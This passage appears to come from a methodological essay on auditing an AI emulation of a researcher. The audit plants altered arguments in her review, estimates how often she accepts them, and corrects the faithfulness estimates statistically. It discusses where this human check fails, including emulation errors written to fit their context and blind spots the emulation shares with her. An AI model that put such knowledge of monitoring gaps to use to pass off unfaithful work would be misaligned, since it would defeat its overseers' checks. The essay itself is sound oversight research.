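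The effect may be smaller for a researcher than for the participants in these experiments. They believed they had already given the altered answer, while she is reading an unlabeled argument and deciding whether she agrees. Falsely labeling the argument as hers would make her situation more like theirs, which is another reason to avoid labels. Invalid arguments that keep her usual conclusion should also affect her later views less than valid arguments for a view she rejects.

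### Asking for consent

A strong objection to planting altered arguments secretly is that it deceives the researcher whose judgment the builders depend on. They will need her again whenever they have a new version of the emulation. If she discovers that they rewrote her arguments and let her endorse the results, she may refuse to help or start reading every page for tricks. By then, she could also have repeated one of the altered arguments to a colleague.

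Keeping the tests secret from the researcher has little benefit. It gives the best measure of how she reads when she expects no tests, but it works only once, because she will know about the tests after the first debriefing.

The usual reply is that she can consent to tests without knowing when they will come, which preserves most of the measurement, though "most" is a guess. She still has to judge each argument on its content, because the builders have told her nothing that would identify the altered ones. In the experiments by Marchant and colleagues, the effect of doubt faded within a few trials, so a researcher who agreed to tests a month ago may have stopped thinking about them. Her doubt may last longer than theirs, however, because she has signed an agreement about deliberate changes, and those participants had only a hint that someone might be careless.

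General consent is still the best policy for most audits, but the resulting rate may understate how often the researcher accepts altered arguments when she reads with no test in mind. Her guess at the end of the review about how many items were altered can help the builders judge whether it does. If she guesses 50 of the 96, she was probably searching for alterations throughout, and the rate is closer to one from an explicit hunt.

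To see how much searching changes her verdicts, the builders can add a final session in which they tell her to look for alterations. If she accepts 5 of 12 altered items under general consent and 2 of 12 while searching, the difference could easily be chance. But if she still accepts 5 of 12 while searching, asking her to read more carefully probably won't solve the problem.

The request for consent could read:

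> Someone may alter some of the arguments in this review, including arguments from your own work. We won't tell you which ones or how many until the review is over, when we will show you every change. Until then, please don't quote, share or build on anything you read here. You can stop at any time.

The request should also mention any false labels and who will see the researcher's results, since she may not want her colleagues to know that she endorsed 8 bad arguments out of 24.

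Participants in the political experiments could quit and have their data erased, and they agreed to its use only after the debriefing. The researcher should have the same rights. But if she withdraws her results and the builders still cite her approvals as evidence, they should disclose that an audit took place and that she withdrew the results, because otherwise people will hear only about the audits that went well.

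### Debriefing item by item

Strandberg and colleagues waited until after the final ratings to explain the alterations so they could see how long the changes lasted, but an audit has no reason to wait. Their experiments can't show how well an immediate debriefing works, though research on misleading information is somewhat encouraging. Sagana and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warning people after they had received misleading information cut its effect to less than half, and more specific warnings worked better. That research concerns memories of events, so the benefit for opinions may differ.

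A general announcement that some items were false would leave the researcher guessing. The person running the debriefing should instead go through all 24 altered items, including the ones she rejected:

1. Show her the altered and unaltered versions side by side, with the changed sentence marked.
2. Explain why the answer key says she should have rejected it, and show her any documents it cites.
3. Ask which version, if either, she agrees with now.
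4. Ask her to write a sentence or two in favor of the view she holds.

The last step is included because explaining a position may help make it stick, and this should work for her real position too. If she defends the altered version, the rule for disputed items applies. She should also get a list of the unaltered items, so that she doesn't keep distrusting arguments that really are hers or her emulation's.

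The debriefing is hard to time when the review has several sessions. Debriefing her after the first would teach her what the alterations look like, and the later sessions would then measure how well she had learned it. But if the sessions are a week apart and she hears nothing until the end, some altered arguments will have had three weeks to become fixed in her memory. The best schedule fits the eight hours into two consecutive days, with a debriefing at the end of the second. If that isn't possible, she should be debriefed after each session, and the builders should report the false acceptance rate for each session separately.

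Planting in everyday work needs a stricter rule, because she may act on a page as soon as she approves it. The software should prevent anyone from sending or publishing an altered page, and should reveal the alteration to her by the end of the day. This regular feedback on what she missed will probably make her more watchful. That is fine if the planting continues for as long as she uses the emulation, but if it stops, the measured rate of false acceptance may no longer apply.

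### Checking her views later

To find out whether the review changed her views, the builders need a record of them from before it. About a month ahead, she can rate her agreement, from 0 to 100, with each statement on a long list. The list should include the 12 views that the altered arguments will contradict and 12 similar views that the review won't touch. She should rate the statements again a week after the debriefing, and preferably once more after a few months, since the political experiments followed people for only a week.

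Suppose the 12 views that the arguments contradicted have moved an average of 9 points towards the altered versions, and the other 12 have moved an average of 2 points in the direction the builders picked beforehand for comparison. If her rating of a single statement typically varies by 10 points from one occasion to the next, the 7-point difference between these averages will typically be off by about 4 points (10 × √(1/12 + 1/12)). A difference of 7 points is therefore some evidence of a real shift, but a real shift of 3 or 4 points would be indistinguishable from chance.

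The averages can't show that the review didn't change her views, so someone should also check her ratings of individual statements. If a rating has crossed the midpoint or moved by more than, say, 25 points, they can show her the earlier rating and both versions of the argument again. She may say that the altered argument persuaded her, and she should be free to change her mind for good reasons. But the builders should set aside her verdicts on emulated items that depend on this view, at least until she has had time to reconsider it, and report that they did so.

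### Keeping altered text out of the record

If an altered paragraph gets into the researcher's notes and the builders later retrain the emulation on everything she has written, the emulation could repeat the altered argument as its own opinion.

Her own comments are harder to find than the altered arguments. If she wrote two sentences defending version D, a search for the text of version D may miss them because they are in her own words. And if the builders train the emulation on the arguments she approved, every altered argument she accepted will be treated as an example of what she believes.

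The whole review should stay in a separate system that the training process can't read. After the debriefing, the preparer and the researcher should search her notes, drafts, messages and conversations with AI assistants for distinctive phrases from the altered items and from her comments on them. They should delete what they find or mark it clearly as test material. If an altered argument has reached a publication, she should correct it publicly. If it has reached the emulation's training data, the builders should remove it and retrain from a version of the model that predates the review, since deleting the text doesn't remove what the model has learned from it.

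One copy of the altered items should remain with the answer key, outside the project, because nobody could check the audit without it.

The next audit will also need documents that show what she believes. Anything she writes after this review could reflect an altered argument, even if she copied none of it. For the views those arguments contradicted, the next answer key should rely on documents from before the review, or on later ones that agree with the earlier ones.

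## Calculating the rate and applying it to the emulated work

The emulated items have no answer key, but the researcher's verdicts on the altered and own items can help to estimate how many of the emulated ones are faithful. Suppose she completes a larger review than the 96-item one above, with these results:

| Items | Accepted | Acceptance rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14% to 40% |
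| Own | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| Emulated | 77 of 100 | 77% | 68% to 84% |

Her false-acceptance rate is 25% and her false-rejection rate is 10%. The builders want to know how many of the 100 emulated items are faithful, and how much they can trust the 77 she accepted.

### The interval around each rate

The intervals account for chance in which arguments the preparer chose. With 40 other alterations of the same kinds, the researcher might have accepted 7 or 14. The method used to calculate a 95% interval should produce one that contains the true rate in 95% of such repetitions.

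The usual method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a rate r measured on n items is √(r(1 − r)/n). It works badly in small samples. If she had accepted none of the 40 altered items, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if nobody could ever fool her. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that these supposedly 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the table uses:

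(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 10 acceptances out of 40, this is (0.298 ± 0.143) / 1.096, or 14% to 40%.

### How many of the emulated items are faithful

Let p be the share of emulated items that are faithful, s the share of faithful items that she accepts, and f the share of unfaithful items that she accepts. Her overall acceptance rate on emulated items, A, combines the two groups:

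A = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Rearranging gives A − f = p × (s − f), and therefore:

p = (A − f) / (s − f)

The audit measures A directly. It must estimate f from the altered items, under the transfer assumption, and s from her own items, assuming that she accepts faithful emulated work as readily as her own. With the numbers above, p = (0.77 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.52 / 0.65 = 80%.

The researcher would accept about 25 of the 100 emulated items if all of them were unfaithful, and about 90 if all of them were faithful. She accepted 77, which is four-fifths of the way from 25 to 90.

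Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for medical tests that sometimes give the wrong answer. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had found that the rapid test detected 94% of infections but gave a positive result for 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is that 2.4% of the women had HIV, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the earlier study included so few uninfected people.

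The formula does not require the audit to contain the same share of bad arguments as the emulation's ordinary work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it to correct the scores that AI judges give to other models. They show that it still works when the test items and the real ones contain different shares of correct answers, provided the judge's error rate for each kind of answer, correct or incorrect, is the same in both sets. That condition would fail if seeing many bad arguments in the audit made the researcher more suspicious than she is in everyday work, and the builders then applied her audit rates to that work.

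### How far to trust an accepted item

If 80 of the 100 emulated items are faithful, her verdicts should divide like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unfaithful | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Of the 77 items she accepted, 72 are faithful, or about 94%. As a formula, this is p × s / A, or 0.80 × 0.90 / 0.77. The equivalent in medicine is the positive predictive value, the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease.

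The share of accepted items that are faithful depends on how many unfaithful items the emulation produced, as well as on the researcher's false-acceptance rate. If a researcher with a 25% false-acceptance rate reviewed 100 items from an emulation that was faithful only 20% of the time, she might accept 18 of the 20 faithful items and would accept about 20 of the 80 unfaithful ones. Only 47% of the items she accepted would then be faithful, rather than the 75% given by subtracting her false-acceptance rate from 100%.

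The 94% is also an average, so it may be higher for pages on deception, which she knows well, and much lower for pages on liability law. In the table, 8 of the 23 items she rejected are faithful, so builders who treated every rejection as a mistake by the emulation would train it out of some views she really holds.

### How uncertain these estimates are

Her true false-acceptance rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives a faithful share of 83% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher. The range is narrow because a higher false-acceptance rate reduces both the numerator and the denominator. Between the same two rates, the share of accepted items that are faithful falls from 97% to 86%.

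The other two rates are uncertain as well. If s were 96%, at the top of its interval, the faithful share would be 73%, and if it were 77%, at the bottom, the share would be 100%. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources of error. Before making some small-sample adjustments, they estimate the variance of p as:

(A(1 − A)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of emulated items, m₀ the number of altered items and m₁ the number of own items. The standard error is the square root of the variance. With their adjustments, the 95% interval for the faithful share runs from about 62% to 100%, so the builders can't tell whether the emulation gets more than a third of its arguments wrong or almost none.

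About half of this variance comes from the limited number of emulated items and 46% from the limited number of own items. The altered items contribute only 5%, because the emulation seems to be mostly faithful and f matters only for the unfaithful part. Dividing the test items by Lee and colleagues' rule, with about 25 altered and 55 own items instead of 40 of each, would shrink the interval by only about one point on each side. The altered items also matter more for judging the accepted work. A similar approximation gives an interval of about 86% to 100% for the share of accepted items that are faithful, and the altered items contribute nearly 40% of that estimate's variance.

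### What happens if the borrowed rates are wrong

These intervals cover only sampling error. They are valid only if f and s are the right rates for the emulation's work, and adding more altered items can't correct a mistake in that assumption.

| Unfaithful items she accepts (f) | Faithful items she accepts (s) | Faithful share of emulated items | Faithful share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
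| 25% | 90% | 80% | 94% |
| 40% | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| 60% | 90% | 57% | 66% |
| 77% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| 60% | 80% | 85% | 88% |

If she accepts 60% of the emulation's own errors, perhaps because they are harder to notice than the planted ones, a third of the items she approved are unfaithful. If she accepts 77% of them, the estimated faithful share is zero, because she would have accepted 77 of the 100 items even if all were unfaithful. Her verdicts on the emulated items are the same in every row, so they can't show which row is right.

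The borrowed s can be wrong too. She may accept 90% of her own arguments but only 80% of faithful emulated ones, for example because many are about subjects on which she hasn't made up her mind. She would then have accepted no more than 80 items from a perfect emulation, so 77 acceptances would raise the estimated faithful share to 95%. In the last row, both rates are wrong and the errors partly cancel. Builders should publish a table like this next to their main estimate, since readers may disagree about which row is most plausible.

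### When she can hardly tell good arguments from bad ones

The formula divides by s − f, the gap between her acceptance rates for faithful and unfaithful items. Statisticians call this gap Youden's J. As the gap shrinks, small chance variations in the data change the estimate more.

| s | f | Gap | Effect of one more acceptance among 100 emulated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 65 points | 1.5 points |
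| 90% | 60% | 30 points | 3.3 points |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 85% | 5 points | 20 points |

Chance alone typically changes the number of acceptances by about 4. If the gap between the researcher's acceptance rates for good and bad arguments is 65 points, that moves the estimated faithful share by 6 points, but if the gap is 10 points, it moves it by about 40. If the gap is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, because her acceptance rate would be the same whatever the emulation wrote.

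This can happen with real arguments. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Evans and colleagues asked people whether short arguments were valid. When the conclusion was believable, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", people accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. If an emulation usually reaches conclusions its original likes, she could likewise accept its invalid arguments about as often as its valid ones.

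The formula also gives impossible answers when A isn't between f and s. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether the titles that language models recommended were really in a catalog. For one catalog, the judge's error rate on titles that weren't there was estimated from only 3 examples, and three of the four corrected estimates were below zero. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports 35 corrected accuracy figures for AI judges, of which 30 were above 100%. For 28 of them, the whole 95% interval was above 100%, which a small sample is unlikely to explain. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible estimate can mean the borrowed rates don't apply to the new data. Someone who gets 110% for an emulation should therefore check whether the rates apply before rounding the answer down to 100%.

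It is best to calculate an interval for the gap before using the formula. In the worked example, the gap is 65 points, with a rough interval of 49 to 81. If the interval includes zero, the builders should report that the researcher's verdicts can't show how much of the work is faithful.

Builders need to measure the gap again for each new version of the emulation. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one AI judge mark biology answers by two language models. The judge's gap was 38 points for one model's answers and 9 points for the other's. In one of the subjects Fiedler tested, using a single set of rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Builders could make the same mistake if they measured the researcher's rates on last year's emulation and used them to show that this year's had improved. A newer emulation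 may make more convincing mistakes, so the researcher could accept more of its work even if it were no more faithful.

### How many items the audit needs

The usual approximation for the number of altered items needed to estimate a false-acceptance rate near r, with margin of error m, is n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m². For a rate near 25% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.01, or about 72 altered items. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

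A perfect result is also weak evidence if the sample is small. If the researcher accepts none of 30 altered items, her true rate could still be about 10%, since someone with that rate would accept none of 30 about 4% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives this approximate upper limit. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude that the drug can't cause that effect.

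The number of hours matters more to the researcher than the number of altered items. The earlier sections allowed five minutes per item. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists took 469 hours to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of research papers, or 9.5 minutes per criticism. They had to check each criticism against a long paper, whereas an audit item is a short, self-contained argument. But the audit also asks for reasons and a restatement, so five minutes may be optimistic.

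The table assumes that a quarter of the review consists of altered items.

| What the builders want to know | Altered items | All items | Hours at 5 minutes | Hours at 9.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rate near 25%, to within about 17 points | 24 | 96 | 8 | 15 |
| A rate near 25%, to within 10 points | 72 | 288 | 24 | 46 |
| A rate near 25%, to within 5 points | 288 | 1,152 | 96 | 182 |
| That the rate is below about 10%, if she accepts none | 30 | 120 | 10 | 19 |
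| That the rate is below about 5%, if she accepts none | 60 | 240 | 20 | 38 |

Reviewing the 180 items in the worked example would take between 15 and 29 hours. Narrowing the interval for the faithful share to 10 points on either side would take about 640 items, or more than 50 hours even at five minutes each, and few researchers will agree to that. A one-day audit can show that a researcher accepts altered arguments very often, but not that she almost never does. Planting items in her daily work is the most realistic way to get a precise rate.

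### Rates for different alterations

The overall rate of 25% combines how well the researcher checks arguments with how well she recognizes her own views. Suppose she accepts 3 of 20 invalid arguments (15%) and 7 of 20 valid arguments for views she rejects (35%). The builders can then weight these two rates by the kinds of mistakes they expect the emulation to make. If they think four-fifths of its unfaithful items are valid arguments for views she doesn't hold, f should be 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 35%, or 31%. The estimated faithful share then falls from 80% to 78%, and the share of accepted items that are faithful falls from 94% to 91%.

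Smaller groups give less certain rates. The interval for 3 of 20 runs from 5% to 36%, and the interval for 7 of 20 runs from 18% to 57%, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Dividing the items among all six types of alteration would leave fewer than seven of each, enough to notice if she accepted every swapped premise but too few to estimate a rate for any type. The preparer should choose two or three groups before the review and publish the raw counts for the rest.

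### Items that come from the same argument

The calculations so far treat each verdict as independent evidence. Suppose the preparer made the 40 altered items from only 10 arguments, altering each four different ways. The researcher will probably catch all four alterations of an argument she knows well, and may miss all four if the argument confuses her. The 40 verdicts then provide less evidence than 40 verdicts on unrelated arguments would.

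The loss depends on how strongly verdicts within a group are correlated. For n items in groups of k, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of items is n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). If the correlation is 0.3, the 40 items in groups of four count as 40 / 1.9, or about 21 independent items, and the interval around 25% widens from 14–40% to about 11–46%.

Nobody can estimate the correlation well from an audit this small. Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small samples, the usual adjustment for groups didn't produce reliable intervals, while a Bayesian model that included the groups did. It is simpler to use each argument once and take the arguments from as many papers as possible. The same applies to the emulated items, since 100 arguments from 25 long answers are less informative than 100 from separate answers.

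### Why another researcher's rate won't do

Applying the average false-acceptance rate from a few researchers to everyone else can give wrong estimates for individual researchers. Suppose two researchers each accept 77 of 100 items from their own emulations and 90% of their own work. If the first accepts 25% of altered items and the second accepts 60%, the estimated shares of faithful items are 80% and 57%. Using their average rate of 42.5% would give 73% for both, which is too low for the first emulation and too high for the second.

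We can expect such differences, since even whole committees of experts often disagree. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use the planted images partly to identify individual security officers who miss too many threats, so they don't rely on an average across officers.

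Results from other researchers could still help to plan an audit, for example by showing which alterations are too easy.

### Ability and willingness to accept

The altered items alone can't show whether a researcher has become better at recognizing bad arguments or just less willing to accept any argument. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same point about people who watch for rare signals.

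Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each argument gives the reviewer an impression of how acceptable it is, and that she accepts the argument if this impression is strong enough. Good arguments make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so some bad arguments pass and some good ones fail. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, shows how strong an impression she requires:

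d′ = z(s) − z(f)

c = −½ × (z(s) + z(f))

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(25%) is −0.67. In the worked example, d′ is 1.28 + 0.67, or about 1.96, and c is −½ × (1.28 − 0.67), or about −0.30. A d′ of zero would mean she couldn't tell the groups apart. The negative c means she leans towards accepting.

Suppose that in the next audit she accepts 10% of the altered items and 75% of her own. Her false-acceptance rate has fallen by more than half, but d′ is still 1.96 and c has risen to +0.30, so she has only become stricter. If the emulation is still 80% faithful, the share of accepted items that are faithful rises from 94% to 97%, but she now rejects 20 of the 80 faithful items, up from 8. That may be worthwhile before publication but wasteful when she is only looking for ideas. If she had instead accepted 10% of the altered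 items and still 90% of her own, d′ would have risen to 2.56. This would suggest a real improvement but not establish one, because with 40 items of each type the interval around a d′ of 1.96 runs from about 1.3 to 2.6.

This separation isn't perfect. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 airport security officers search X-ray images, then search again after being told to call bags suspicious more readily. Their d′ fell, although only the instruction had changed. The formula assumes that the officers' impressions vary as much for bags with a prohibited item as for bags without one, which probably wasn't true.

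The assumption seems safer for arguments. Trippas and colleagues reanalyzed 22 studies in which 993 people judged syllogisms and rated their confidence, and found no consistent sign that one group varied more than the other. They also found that, on average, a believable conclusion made people more willing to accept an argument but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If the same is true of the researcher, she may accept a flawed page because she likes its conclusion and demands less of it, even though she is still able to see the fault.

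## Whether planted alterations are as hard to notice as the emulation's own errors

The calculations above rely on the transfer assumption that the researcher accepts the emulation's own errors as often as the altered items. Only the average acceptance rates have to match, so individual errors don't have to resemble each other.

The best evidence on whether planted alterations are as hard to notice as the emulation's own errors comes from other fields where people have compared planted errors with real ones or have relied on planted ones for years.

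### Why the emulation's errors may be harder to notice

A planted alteration usually changes one sentence of an argument that used to hold together, so the rest may still match the original sentence instead of the new one. An emulation writes the whole argument to fit its own mistake, so no sentence looks out of place. Suppose it recommends that AI developers buy insurance, with premiums based on the developers' own estimates of the risk. Each later step follows, and the page sounds like the researcher. But she has argued for years that nobody should trust companies to estimate their own risks, and she would reject the plan if she noticed that it depends on those estimates.

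The emulation may also have learned her blind spots. Suppose her papers always treat a company as a single decision-maker, and the emulation does the same when it argues that a large enough fine will make any developer careful. That argument ignores the managers who would earn a bonus for an early release and never pay the fine. She would see the problem after enough reflection, but a colleague would probably see it sooner because she makes the same simplification herself.

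AI models can share blind spots in this way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes. It isn't known whether an emulation and the person it imitates share mistakes to a similar degree.

People also tend to overlook mistakes that lead to results they expect. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave candidates for research jobs a programming task and randomly varied whether a simple coding mistake would produce an expected or an unexpected result. Candidates were more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. The emulation's mistakes will mostly lead to conclusions the researcher expects.

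The answer key may widen the difference, because it can include only alterations that are provably wrong. Some of the emulation's own errors will be in emphasis or priority that nobody could document well enough for a key, and those are probably among the hardest to notice.

Planted alterations could also be harder to notice than most of the emulation's own errors, if the preparer works hard to hide them. The failures Dennett mentioned in the GPT-3 answers, for example, were obvious.

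Litvak says the most important limitation of the test with 100 planted errors is that they may not be as hard to notice as real ones. The planted errors may be unlike real ones, or the mix of types may be wrong. Weighting the researcher's rates by type can correct a wrong mix, but it doesn't help if real errors of each type are harder to notice than planted errors of the same type.

### Comparing planted errors with real ones

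The cleanest comparison comes from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tested whether AI models can review code that describes a circuit. For each of 42 designs, the test included a correct version and two faulty ones. One faulty version contained a real mistake that a language model had made while writing the code. The other was the correct version with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator. Twelve AI reviewers judged the versions one at a time. They missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the twelve missed more real faults than planted ones. They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in both parts of the test (22% and 21%), so a change in strictness doesn't explain the gap.

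Mahmud suggests that a planted change is easy to see because it alters one visible symbol, whereas a language model surrounds its mistake with code that looks right. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The 504 verdicts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 42 designs and different models may miss the same faults. Qwen models wrote the real faults, and none of the reviewers were Qwen models. A reviewer that shares the writer's blind spots might miss even more.

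Mahmud nearly overstated the problem because quirks of the simulator had made correct logic look faulty in six of the original 120 designs. These six accounted for half of the faults that the reviewers seemed to miss. Builders who collect real errors from an emulation could make the same mistake by counting faithful items as errors that the researcher missed.

A test with database answers found a wider gap, but it is harder to interpret. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers with a low confidence score. They planted errors in answers labeled as correct. For the four types of error that only an AI judge could catch, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers, compared with only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had produced itself.

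However, Venkat and Anjali used the same answers without the planted errors as controls, and the system withheld at least a third of these correct answers too.

| Planted error | Withheld with the error | Withheld without it | Newly withheld because of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time period | 90% | 42% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a total instead of an average | 75% | 38% | 26 of 37 |
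| Answer to a different question | 75% | 33% | 29 of 40 |
| Incomplete answer | 70% | 33% | 28 of 40 |

The last column leaves out the answers that the system would have withheld anyway. Among the remaining answers, the system still caught 70% to 91% of the planted errors.

The 43.7% for real errors needs a similar correction, but a wrong answer has no unaltered version to serve as a control. The closest substitute is the system's correct answers, of which it withheld 35.7%. If it would have withheld the same share of wrong answers for reasons unrelated to their errors, then it caught only about 12% of the remaining errors (8.0 / 64.3), so the correction widens the gap.

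That 12% is rough, since the wrong answers may come from harder questions. The labels are also uncertain. A language model decided which answers were wrong, and when Venkat and Anjali repeated the labeling with a rebuilt version, it relabeled 114 answers as right, more than a quarter of those first labeled wrong.

Both studies tested AI checkers, not people judging whether an argument represents their own views. The BMJ trials tested people, but only on planted errors. The two AI studies are good reason to suspect that the researcher accepts a larger share of the emulation's errors than of the altered items, but they don't establish the size of the difference.

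### Estimating unknown software faults from planted ones

Software engineers have used a version of the transfer assumption since the 1970s, when H. D. Mills suggested planting known faults in a program to estimate how many unknown ones it contains. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) gives an example in which someone plants 100 faults without telling the testers, who find 73 of them and 219 real ones. If the testers find both kinds equally easily, they have also found 73% of the real faults. The program therefore started with 219 / 0.73 = 300 real faults, and 81 remain.

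If the testers actually found only half of the real faults, the program started with 438 and 219 remain, yet their results would look the same. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report that credits Mills with the idea, warns that some faults may be consistently hard to find, in which case the method may in effect count only the easier ones.

According to *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013), the practical use of planting faults is to check how effectively experts test a program's security. This is closer to what an audit does, but a score on planted faults is still weak evidence of how well someone finds real ones unless both are equally easy to find.

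One experiment gives some support to the assumption that planted errors are as hard to notice as natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes 17 programs that different people wrote for the same task. The experimenters made 408 versions with one planted fault each and measured how long each version ran before failing. Both planted and natural faults could be very hard to find, which the experimenters took as evidence that the two kinds were about equally hard. But the two kinds could cover the same range of difficulty and still differ on average. Planted faults of the same type also varied in difficulty, so choosing the right types of alteration doesn't guarantee the right difficulty.

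Occasionally, a planted fault corrected a natural one. Similarly, if the emulation in an audit has misstated the researcher's view, an alteration might accidentally restore it, and she would be right to accept the altered item.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind such estimates troubling and advises readers not to trust the results much. Still, an estimate with known weaknesses is better than a guess, and the chapter recommends comparing several estimates made in different ways. People still use planted errors this way. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker for published AI papers found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. The paper infers that the checker's count of real mistakes may be too low, but the 60% figure shows how much too low only if the checker finds real mistakes at the same rate.

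### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have far more data on whether planted items predict real performance, from the fictional threats that their software projects into X-ray images of bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

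Reliability measures how well the scores distinguish one screener from another. It is 0 if the differences between scores are pure chance and 1 if they reflect only real differences between screeners. In the study, reaching 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 projected images per screener. Reaching 0.8, the study's recommended minimum when a low score has consequences, took an average of 214. These numbers depend on how much screeners differ, so they don't carry over directly to researchers, but an audit with 24 or 40 altered items is unlikely to rank researchers well.

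Reliability fell over the four years as the average detection rate rose towards 90%, leaving less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognize the projected pictures. An audit that keeps reusing the same alterations would have the same problem.

The scores did predict how screeners performed in the covert tests. Screeners whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting someone who catches 90% of projected threats to catch 90% of real ones.

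Altered arguments could likewise show that one way of reviewing catches more errors than another, while overstating how many errors each catches. That would be enough to choose between two response forms, but calculating how many approved items are faithful requires the actual rate at which reviewers catch errors.

Unrealistic images may explain part of the difference at airports. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners rated 34% of the projected images as having a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They rated 65% of the images projected onto loose items in trays this way, and 8% of those projected into bags. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons, just as a researcher could learn to look for traces of editing. But the covert tests may have been harder, since the airport's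 staff decided what to hide and where.

### Using the emulation's own errors

The most direct remedy is to base the altered items on errors the emulation has made. Before the review, colleagues can compare some of its output with the researcher's dated writing and record every error they can confirm. If the emulation often turns her conditional claims into general ones, or gives a collaborator's reasons as hers, the preparer can make the same changes to other arguments. The preparer can also have the emulation rewrite the whole argument around the changed premise, which should make the error fit its surroundings better than editing one sentence would. The checkers then have to confirm that the result is still wrong for the reason given in the answer key.

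Colleagues can also put some confirmed errors into the review exactly as the emulation wrote them, provided the researcher hasn't seen them. Her verdicts on these directly measure how often she accepts real errors of the kinds colleagues can find. The builders should report this rate separately from the false-acceptance rate, since nobody altered these items. If she accepts 5 of 20 altered items and 10 of 20 confirmed errors, the transfer assumption looks doubtful, though a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

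#### Errors that nobody has found

Confirmed errors are a biased sample because someone had to notice them. Suppose the emulation has made 100 errors, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and both the researcher and her colleagues catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The colleagues will collect 54 obvious errors and only 4 subtle ones. The researcher would accept about 16% of new items with that mix, but 42% of a representative sample of the emulation's errors.

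Litvak considers correcting for this by dividing the number of errors found of each type by the share of that type that reviewers catch. In this example, 54 / 0.9 gives 60 and 4 / 0.1 gives 40, which are the true numbers. But the builders would have to measure those shares with planted errors, so they would need the transfer assumption again. Litvak points out that the correction also fails for any type that nobody catches.

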